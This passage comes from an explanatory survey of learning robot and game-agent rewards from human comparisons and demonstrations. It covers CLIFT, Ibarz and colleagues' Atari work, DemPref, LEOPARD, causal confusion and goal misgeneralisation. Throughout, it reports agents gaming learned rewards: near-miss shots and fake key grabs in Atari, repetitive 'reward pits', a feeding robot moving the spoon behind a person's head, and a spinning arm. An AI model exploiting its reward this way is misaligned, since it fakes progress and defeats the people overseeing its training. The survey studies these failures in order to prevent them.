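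Training can amplify such mistakes while the robot seems to improve. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. Most early failures achieved little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored higher, so training turned some of the low-scoring failures into wrong-drawer ones.

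Nothing blocked the camera in this case, and a person would have noticed the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues largely removed the effect by rescoring each attempt on images in which they had returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position.

### CLIFT: an operator's standards for a humanoid robot

In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used human comparisons to correct a vision-language model's scores. They wanted a reward that reflects progress, quality of execution and safety, which they describe as the criteria an operator uses to accept or reject a robot's attempt. The robot was a Unitree G1 humanoid with multi-fingered hands. Its initial policy was Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device model after supervised training on two hours of remote-controlled demonstrations per task.

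One expert compared 100 pairs of attempts, drawn from the demonstrations and the robot's own early runs. In each pair, the expert chose the attempt that did the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts. The expert saw each attempt from three viewpoints, two from the robot's head and one from outside, which made an illusion like the hidden grasp less likely to fool them.

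The language model GPT-5.5 then scored the frames of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a written list of milestones and of failures that force a score of 0. It scored each attempt 12 times, and the results varied. Chen and colleagues kept one set of scores per attempt, chosen so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. For example, if the expert preferred attempt A to attempt B, and the totals were 60 or 75 for A and 65 or 70 for B, they could keep 75 for A and either total for B. They then trained a smaller vision-language model to predict the selected scores and used it, unchanged, as the reward model for all three tasks.

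Google's service accepts training examples but gives no access to the model's internals, so ordinary reinforcement learning was impossible. CLIFT puts the reward into the examples instead. It cuts each attempt into short stretches of action and compares each stretch with others that began in a similar-looking situation. A stretch gets the label "positive" if the reward over the next 1.8 seconds is in the top 30%, and "negative" otherwise. The policy learns to predict the actions that go with each label, and at run time it is always given the label "positive". A mediocre result can still get that label in a situation where most attempts fail.

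Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of this, with 100 attempts per task in each. They also applied the same procedure to π0.5, a robot model with public weights.

| Task | Gemini, before | Gemini, after | π0.5, before | π0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack an object in a box | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Insert a bottle in a cup carrier | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Pass a plate from hand to hand | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

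Failed attempts were useful too. A simpler version that copied only the 30% of attempts with the highest total reward reached about 84% on the plate task, compared with 96% for the full method. The Gemini-based robot also learned to turn a box before grasping it and to retry after a failed insertion, though the demonstrations showed neither. FLORA's reward penalises backing up for a second try, but CLIFT compares a retry only with what other attempts achieved from a similar position.

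These results are better evidence about task success than about the expert's standards, because Chen and colleagues scored each trial as a success or failure and did not report smoothness or safety separately. They also tested the robot on the same 5 to 10 starting layouts per task that it had practised on. They did not try the uncorrected scores, so we don't know how much the 100 comparisons contributed. The contribution may be modest, because each attempt appeared in about one comparison. Each of the two attempts in a comparison has 12 sets of scores, which makes 144 possible pairs. The comparison rules out the pairs that disagree with the expert's choice, but many may remain, and the frame-by-frame scores still come from the language model.

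## Atari games: demonstrations and comparisons combined

An operator who compares clips can only reward what the agent has already done. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come after a long series of correct jumps and climbs, so an agent that starts with random moves gives the operator almost nothing to reward. Comparisons also convey information slowly. A person judges about 750 pairs an hour, and each answer carries about one bit at most, while an hour of play records 54,000 actions. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on demonstrations as well as comparisons. An expert game tester recorded a few games, and an annotator compared clips of the agent's own play.

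### The training protocol

The agent is a neural network that estimates the return from each of 18 possible joystick moves and usually makes the move with the highest estimate. Cloning the expert therefore means adjusting the estimates until the expert's move beats all the others by a fixed margin. Training runs in this order:

1. Clone the expert from the demonstrations.
2. Let the clone play, pick random pairs of 1.7-second clips, and have the annotator compare 500 of them.
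3. Fit a reward model to the answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula and the same 10% allowance for random answers as in the backflip experiments.
4. Train the agent on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from the reward model.
5. Let the agent play for 100,000 steps while reinforcement learning adjusts it to the reward model. Then have the annotator compare new clips, and refit the reward model. Repeat this 500 times.

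The agent needs a second round of training on the demonstrations because its estimates include future reward, and in the first round the untrained reward model produced only small random numbers. The agent keeps the demonstrations in memory for the whole run, and the margin requirement still applies to them. Training therefore always pulls the agent towards the expert's moves, whatever reward they earn.

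Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score and hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent. They dropped the ensemble of reward models that Christiano and colleagues had used, because choosing clips by the models' disagreement did no better than choosing them at random and slowed training.

### Automatic labels

In some runs the system also generated labels without the annotator. It paired each clip from the first 500 comparisons with a random demonstration clip and labeled the demonstration clip as preferred, which produced 1,000 extra labels.

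These labels contain no direct information about the score. They only separate the expert's play from the clone's, which is what a discriminator does. Suppose the reward model had no other labels, and leave aside the allowance for random answers. Write p_expert(c) and p_clone(c) for how often a clip c turns up in each player's games. The best-fitting reward for the clip is then

$$r(c)=\ln\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(c)}{p_{\text{clone}}(c)}+\text{constant}$$

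If a kind of clip makes up 8% of the expert's play and 2% of the clone's, its reward is ln 4 (about 1.4) higher than that of a kind equally common in both. Apart from a constant, this is AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), applied to whole clips. Ibarz and colleagues describe the automatic labels as closely related to GAIL.

Unlike GAIL, though, the system does not update its automatic labels as the agent improves, because they compare the expert only with the first clone. The annotator's answers also come to outnumber the automatic labels, which fall from two-thirds of the first 1,500 labels to 13% of the final 7,800. The agent is therefore rewarded at first mostly for resembling the expert, but later mostly for doing what the annotator prefers.

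### Results in nine games

Six of the nine games came from the earlier comparison experiments. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent exploring at random makes little progress in them. Each agent played for 50 million steps. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133.

In most runs, a simulated annotator picked the clip with the higher true score. In the others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning did the labeling. At 750 labels an hour, a person needs about nine hours to complete the full labeling schedule, while the demonstrations for each game took between 12 and 84 minutes to play.

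The table compares the expert's average score with that of agents trained on demonstrations, automatic labels and 6,800 simulated comparisons. The last column is for agents that had the demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Expert | Agent, learned reward | Agent, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
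| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Even without the automatic labels, agents trained on demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. In seven of the nine games, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation. Ibarz and colleagues call the results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, and even a perfect imitator of the expert could not have matched them. However, the expert played Pong poorly, losing by eight points on average. In six of the nine games, the agent scored well below the expert.

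The worst result was on Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface its submarine, which the player has to do from time to time. Losing a game did it little harm, because it could use the time saved to shoot more enemies. Comparisons also conveyed poorly how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting, since a consistent annotator's answers show only which clip is better. The reward model can learn the size of that difference only from other pairs of clips that happen to link the two.

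Demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and more comparisons did not help in Hero. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule beat one with the full schedule and no demonstrations. Using a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, made a significant difference, and using half worked about as well as using all of them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

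### Where the demonstrations got in the way

The Enduro expert drove poorly. Agents that learned from comparisons alone scored about 1,600, compared with 1,200 for those that also had demonstrations and automatic labels, and additional comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues found that phasing out the margin requirement during training improved the Enduro agent but made the Montezuma's Revenge agent worse, so a designer would need to know in advance whether the expert is worth imitating.

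In Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks and lets the ball bounce around behind it. The expert never did this. The reward model learned from the automatic labels to give higher rewards to the expert's way of playing, so scores fell.

In Private Eye, by contrast, comparisons between the agent's own clips seriously damaged its play unless the system added automatic labels. Points are rare in this game, so most pairs of clips contain none and the annotator can only call them equal. The automatic labels gave the reward model differences between clips to learn from.

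Imitation was also fragile. The researchers accidentally blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's frames, and the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Irrelevant blocks had similarly misled GAIL's discriminator, but here the policy itself depended on the irrelevant detail.

### Training on a frozen reward model

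To test whether a reward model that had guided one agent to a high score would help train another, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In no game did the new agents do significantly better than agents trained with continuing comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their true score collapsed while the predicted reward kept rising.

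According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, the agent in Hero fired shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent moved as if to grab a key but didn't take it, and in Private Eye it made moves that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't.

These exploits all arise because the reward model learns from comparisons, which determine a clip's total reward but not how to divide it among the clip's moments. Suppose a clip shows the character approach the key and grab it, and the correct total is 1. A model that gives 0.6 to the approach and 0.4 to the grab predicts the annotator's answers about such clips as well as one that gives everything to the grab. But under the faulty model, an agent can earn unlimited reward by repeatedly approaching the key and backing away, gaining 0.6 with each approach.

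If the comparisons continue, the annotator soon sees near misses beside clips in which nothing happens and rates them equal. The next refit then has to shift the reward from approaching to grabbing. If the model is frozen, nobody corrects it, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out. These models had been trained throughout a successful run, unlike the reward model behind the endless Pong rallies, but they still failed, probably because a new agent starting from scratch tries things the first agent never did.

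Exploits still appeared with online comparisons. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but the agents recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models and concluded that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari.

That conclusion depends on temporary exploits being harmless. The simulated annotator gave feedback every 100,000 steps, but the human annotators labelled new clips only about every six hours, or about every 1.2 million steps. An agent running a chemical plant could do a lot of damage in that time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, for instance when its reward model is uncertain, because timely feedback could otherwise be prohibitively expensive. Online training also gives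 the agent some influence over what the reward model learns, since the clips come from its own behaviour.

### Annotators who tried to steer

Human labels worked about as well as simulated ones in most games, better in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but their answers show they also tried to coach the agent.

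In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Suppose the annotator prefers walking towards a ladder to standing still, and the reward model learns to give 0.2 for the walk and nothing for the walk back. The agent can then collect 0.2 per round trip forever without climbing the ladder. FLORA's progress reward avoids this by giving a negative reward for the walk back, but an annotator comparing clips two at a time has no way to make that penalty offset the reward for walking forward.

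The annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise deaths, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent then sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

The traps persisted even though the annotators kept labelling throughout these runs. New comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts the annotator's preferences incorrectly, but they don't help if the annotator keeps preferring the clip whose behaviour makes no further progress in the game.

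Labelling errors also contributed to the low scores. The contractors mislabelled 5–10% of pairs, and in experiments with simulated annotators this error rate significantly lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge, though it had little effect in most games. Steering had helped in the earlier Enduro experiment, perhaps because catching up with a car usually leads to passing it, while walking towards a ladder is only one of many steps towards a key. A demonstration shows all the steps in order, and Ibarz and colleagues recommend it as the more consistent guide to exploration.

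### DemPref: a rough guess refined by comparisons

Fifty million steps of practice and thousands of comparisons are too many for someone teaching a robot arm at home. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, designed a method called DemPref for this situation. It assumes, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Instead of training the policy on the demonstrations, it uses them to form a probability distribution over the weights w:

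$$P(w\mid\text{demonstrations})\propto\exp\Big(\beta\, w\cdot\sum_i\Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

Here Φ(ξᵢ) is the list of feature totals in demonstration i, and β measures how reliably the person demonstrates. Weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more probable. The robot then generates pairs of movements, and the person's choices between them update the distribution further.

Suppose the robot is considering two sets of weights, one for a person who cares mostly about avoiding an obstacle and one for a person who cares mostly about reaching the goal. After a cautious demonstration, the first set has a probability of 75% and the second 25%. The robot then shows two movements, and the person picks the bolder one. If that choice had a probability of 20% under the first set and 90% under the second, the new probabilities are 40% and 60%. A demonstration can therefore narrow the search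 for the right weights and still be outweighed by later comparisons, whereas the margin requirement in Atari applied for the whole run.

In simulation, Palan and colleagues measured how closely the inferred weights matched the true ones. With one demonstration, the method got as close after 10 questions as it did without demonstrations after 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm reaching task. Three demonstrations were better than one in the landing task but worse in the arm task, where the demonstrations were of lower quality and adding more made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

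Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a real Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once by inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and once by DemPref from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Significantly more people preferred DemPref, both for the robot it trained and as a training system. Many had struggled to control the arm from a keyboard. Inverse reinforcement learning often put too much weight on avoiding the block, and when the researchers moved the block closer for testing, some of these robots didn't try to reach the goal. People did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

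Clumsy controls are one reason to distrust a demonstration; another is that people may not want the agent to act as they do. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. Even a perfect recording of their driving would teach the car the wrong reward, and only asking them how the car should drive could reveal the mismatch.

### Questions a person can answer

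The questions themselves turned out to be a weak point. DemPref looked for pairs of movements for which the robot considered either answer equally likely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that by this standard, showing the same movement twice is a perfect question. It is also a useless one. They proposed choosing the question Q that maximises

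$$I(Q)=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

where H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what the person wanted. For two identical movements both terms are 1 bit, so the question is worth nothing. If half of the plausible weights clearly favour one movement and the other half clearly favour the other, the value is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A car that doesn't know whether its owner likes to merge at 20 or 30 miles per hour would no longer ask about 24.9 against 25.1.

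In tests with a driving simulator, a simulated tossing robot and the Fetch arm, participants rated the new questions as significantly easier to answer. They also preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated tasks. The method can stop by itself once the best remaining question isn't worth the effort of asking.

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that the robot should collect demonstrations before asking questions. A demonstration is equally informative at any point, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. This order was consistently but only slightly better in simulations. The proof assumes that the noisy-choice model describes the person's demonstrations correctly, so it doesn't cover bad demonstrations. They list the harm from too many imprecise demonstrations as an open problem. They also mention later research suggesting that easy questions can make people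 think the robot has learned less than it has.

### Ranking demonstrations above the agent's behaviour

Both approaches use demonstrations and comparisons in separate stages. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this for making training more complex. A method called AILP instead adds a comparison loss to adversarial imitation, but the same paper warns that the two losses may pull the reward model in conflicting directions.

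Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, instead turned all the data into rankings. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks successful demonstrations above everything the agent does and deliberately bad ones below it, and it keeps doing so throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues' automatic labels had ranked the demonstrations only above the first clone's play. For each item i, LEOPARD's reward model tries to raise the probability

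$$P(i\ \text{beats all below it})=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{e^{\beta R_i}+\sum_{k\ \text{below}\ i}e^{\beta R_k}}$$

With β = 1, if a demonstration has a reward of 2 and two of the agent's attempts have rewards of 1 and 0, the probability that the demonstration ranks above both is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 67%. Training would widen the gap between the demonstration's reward and the other two. An ordinary comparison is a ranking of two items, for which the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

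Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with simulated comparisons and 16 runs per setting. They kept the total amount of data about the same, so a mixture of two types used half as much of each. The last row gives whichever result was better, AILP's or that of a two-stage method that learns from demonstrations and then from comparisons.

| Data | Half-cheetah | Cliff walking | Lunar lander | Ant |
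|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| Best other method, comparisons and good demonstrations | 1,540 | 1 | −684 | 150 |

LEOPARD beat both other methods on every task when all of them had comparisons and good demonstrations. The size of its lead may partly reflect the test, because Brown and colleagues chose an amount of data with which LEOPARD did moderately well. The evidence for combining the two kinds of feedback is weaker, since adding comparisons to good demonstrations helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two, and bad demonstrations helped only in cliff walking. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so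 they were probably better than most people's, which favours demonstrations over comparisons.

Ranking every demonstration above everything the agent does is also wrong once the agent surpasses the demonstrator, as it did in Enduro. Brown and colleagues faced the reverse problem in cliff walking, where the agent's early attempts could be as bad as the bad demonstrations, so they stopped ranking the bad demonstrations below the agent's behaviour and ranked them only below the good ones. They made no such exception for an agent that outperforms its good demonstrations, so the reward model can learn about that improvement only from the comparisons.

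## Robot tasks: reward models that predict preferences for the wrong reasons

Designers usually check a reward model on *held-out* comparisons, set aside before training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that a model can get over 90% of these right and still train an agent that nearly always fails. They attribute this to *causal confusion*, in which the model relies on something that accompanied the preferred behaviour in the data but did not make it better. Causal confusion also occurs in cloned driving policies and in language-model rewards that favour long answers.

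### Three simulated tasks

Reacher is the two-jointed arm task from the GAIL experiments. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known reward formula. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the formula, then produced worse behaviour by replacing 20% to 100% of the expert's actions with random ones. They paired each of the 324 runs with every other, giving 52,326 comparisons, and used the formula to decide which run in each pair was better.

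The reward model had no access to the formula, but its input included everything the formula depends on, along with some irrelevant measurements. Tien and colleagues trained one set of agents on the reward model and another on the formula. The last column of the table gives the reward model's average score for each set.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward earned by each |
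|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 / 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The agents that did badly at the task earned far more learned reward than those that did well. Reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the learned reward was at fault.

### Feeding the back of the head

Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The true reward includes the distance penalty −|d|. In most of the runs the spoon approached from the front, where −|d| and −d are equal. At 20 cm, for example, both give −20. The comparisons therefore provided little evidence to distinguish the two formulas. But 10 cm behind the mouth, −|d| gives −10 and −d gives +10.

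The reward model learned something close to −d. It correctly scored feeding the person above spilling the food, but it gave an even higher score to a spoon behind the person's head. The agent moved the spoon towards the person's face and then continued behind the head. It still succeeded in 60% of trials, perhaps because the spoon reached the mouth on the way.

Removing the irrelevant measurements did not help in Feeding because the spoon's position is relevant to the task, and the model was wrong only about how it matters.

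### Why held-out accuracy misleads

The held-out comparisons came from 60 new runs by the same expert with the same kinds of random interference, so they had the same gap. Suppose one run in 1,000 went behind the head. A model that got every comparison involving such a run wrong would lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. But an agent trained on the model moves towards whatever scores highest, and may spend most of its time where the test had almost no data. A model with low average error can therefore still lead to high regret, as later theorems confirm.

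Tien and colleagues measured the gap with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). A designer who chose between the networks by their fit to the training data would have picked the worse one.

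A test can also contain the bad behaviour and still hide it in an average. Robometer, the reward model that Luo and colleagues used to train a robot to open a drawer, scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A=\lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other failures}}$$

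Only about 17% of the initial policy's failures involved the wrong drawer, so λ = 0.17, and the score against other failures must have been about 91%. The model looked accurate because most failures were these easy cases.

Luo and colleagues propose comparing the reward for each kind of outcome with the rewards for the outcomes it could replace. If training penalises KL divergence from the initial policy, an outcome becomes more common when its reward is above the average for those alternatives. They used this rule to predict which of three cube arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, and it eliminated them in the other two. The check needs only runs from the initial policy, but the designer must first think to treat the wrong drawer or the wrong cube as a separate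 category.

### Irrelevant features, mistakes and hidden information

In Reacher, eight of the 13 numbers in the reward model's input were irrelevant, including the speeds of the joints. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the data, so the model gave it a small positive weight. Even a small weight can add a large reward if the agent moves much faster than anything in the data. If the weight is 0.1 and speeds in the data never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.5 to the reward there, but at a speed of 200 it adds 20. The agent folded its arm and spun it. Tien and colleagues found that performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, and improved drastically when all of those features were removed.

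Mistaken preferences also harmed agents' performance in ways that the reward models' accuracy did not show. Tien and colleagues simulated an operator who followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. The reward models' held-out accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, but the agents trained with them did far worse. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data produced worse agents than models with 98.5%. Adding comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make performance worse.

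In a separate set of Feeding runs, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's input. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Yet an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. A policy can learn to hold a spoon level without observing what is on it, but a reward model needs a record of spills to learn that spilling is bad. Reward models that score video can make a similar mistake. Tian and colleagues describe a robot that earned high rewards for apparently steady progress while nuts spilled outside the plate.

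Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. Larger networks gave steady gains only in Feeding, and only with the largest data set. More data did produce roughly the right reward for the half-cheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

Scratching is harder to learn because the tool must touch the right spot, move between touches and not press too hard. The reward model had the measurements for all three conditions but never learned to combine them. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a signal that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched.

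Tien and colleagues also tried two general repairs. The first was to penalise the agent for leaving the states in the training data. A discriminator trained in advance estimated how far it had strayed, but the agent exploited the discriminator's errors too and did even worse. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for such penalties applies to the actual divergence, not to an estimate that the agent can exploit. The second repair was to keep adding comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour for 50 rounds. Performance stayed poor, although continued comparisons had corrected the reward in Pong and other Atari games. They call this test preliminary, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

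### Asking the operator why

A comparison shows which run the operator preferred but not why. Suppose every pair shows a robot picking up either a large red box or a small blue one, and the operator always prefers the large one. The model can predict every answer from colour alone, but if it does, it will wrongly rank a small red box above a large blue one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method in which the operator adds a short reason, such as "the cube is larger".

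A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, the vector ψ, and a trainable encoder turns the robot's run into a vector φ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

If ψ = (1, 0) and φ = (3, 2), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 2). Each part contributes to the reward, and training pushes the first part's contribution to predict the operator's choices by itself. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second part's contribution to be equal for the two runs in each pair.

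This alone would not keep colour out, because the encoder could record redness along the "larger" direction and still predict every choice. The training tasks make that difficult because the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, while the reason for the choice was the same in both. Only size therefore fits the shared direction in both tasks. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same two tasks can still learn to favour red when picking and blue when placing.

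Both models predicted at least 95% of held-out preferences when the colours stayed the same. After Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 60% on picking and 82% on placing, while ReCouPLe's fell to 82% and 94%. In a version that used camera images, the ordinary model scored 17% on picking, so it usually favoured the wrong cube, while ReCouPLe scored 71%. In the version without images, ReCouPLe reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. With twice as many comparisons, the ordinary model reached 69% and ReCouPLe 91%.

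Testing a reward model under changed conditions seems to be a better guide to its usefulness. In another set of simulated tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on an unfamiliar task and the success of the resulting agents. But a designer can swap the colours only after suspecting that colour is the problem. The reasons in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward, whereas real operators may give vague reasons or not know why they preferred a run.

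### Finding comparisons that separate the cues

Data in which the misleading cue and the real goal occur separately would also show which of the two the preferences depend on. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to study this problem. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water is correlated with success. A reward model that learns to reward still water will reward an agent for standing still anywhere.

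The IMPEC method estimates how uncertain the reward model is and picks the run whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most. The operator then places the run in an ordered list by comparing it with a few of the runs already there. Three or four comparisons are enough to place it in a list of ten, and the system can then infer how it compares with all the others.

In a world with lava to avoid, agents trained with IMPEC averaged a return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard method with the same budget of 300 questions. Most of the difference came from how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. IMPEC failed in two of 25 test runs and the standard method in six of 25, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). The standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC. IMPEC did not clearly help in two of the six worlds. The simulated operator also made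 few mistakes, and one wrong answer could put a run in the wrong place and produce many wrong comparisons.

IMPEC can choose only among existing runs. If none of them shows the agent standing still away from the goal, asking about them cannot reveal the error. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, therefore deliberately collected failures to retrain Robometer. In a cup-stacking task, the original Robometer's progress estimate was about 50% before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training a real robot arm on this reward cut its success rate from 45% to 5%.

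The failures came from four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of a person doing the task, and a simulation. Across three tasks, robots trained with the original Robometer succeeded in 40% of trials on average. Adding failures from any one source raised this to between 60% and 73%. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average, but the videos and simulation were competitive and much easier to collect. A person also labelled each training episode as a success or failure, so the reward did not come from Robometer alone.

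Accuracy on recorded attempts again did not reliably predict how well robots trained with a model would perform. The model retrained on simulated failures gave one failed pouring attempt scores that were much too high, close to those from the original model. Yet robots trained with the retrained model poured successfully in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for robots trained with the original.

### Extending an intent to unfamiliar objects

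A reward that fits the training scenes may still give arbitrary scores to objects absent from training. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot should later pack modelling clay too, but not a toothbrush, even though the word "toothbrush" is closer to "paintbrush".

GIFT gives a language model the demonstrations alongside ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and asks what the person was trying to achieve. The answer might be "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the model decides whether the object is relevant to that intent. If it is, the robot applies the reward it learned for the paintbrush. Otherwise, the robot treats the object as a distraction.

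Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. GIFT predicted which of two movements the person would prefer, and it beat the next-best method by about 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods included the same language model without the inferred intent. In a test with real objects and a Franka arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone as a valuable, though it only ranked a few possible movements.

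The result depends on how broadly the language model interprets the demonstrations. A paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but clay fits only the first. GIFT does not yet measure its uncertainty or ask the person which they meant. It also would not correct the feeding robot, because it replaces objects but keeps their positions, so the learned reward would still favour a spoon behind the head.

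### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the policy earns the true reward during training by pursuing a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour, and it keeps pursuing that goal when the reward calls for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to that corner.

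Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, and leave discounting aside. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns at least 0.99 on average, compared with 1 for a mouse that finds the cheese. Training that is accurate only to within 1% may settle for either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead minimise the regret in the worst maze:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\left[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

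Here V(π; θ) is the return of policy π in maze θ. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in a maze where it misses the cheese altogether, however rare such mazes are. In practice, a second program looks for mazes with high regret and presents them more often.

With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse learned to seek the cheese only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of them. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower rates. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible return from the agent's past attempts, and those attempts rarely scored well in the levels that mattered.

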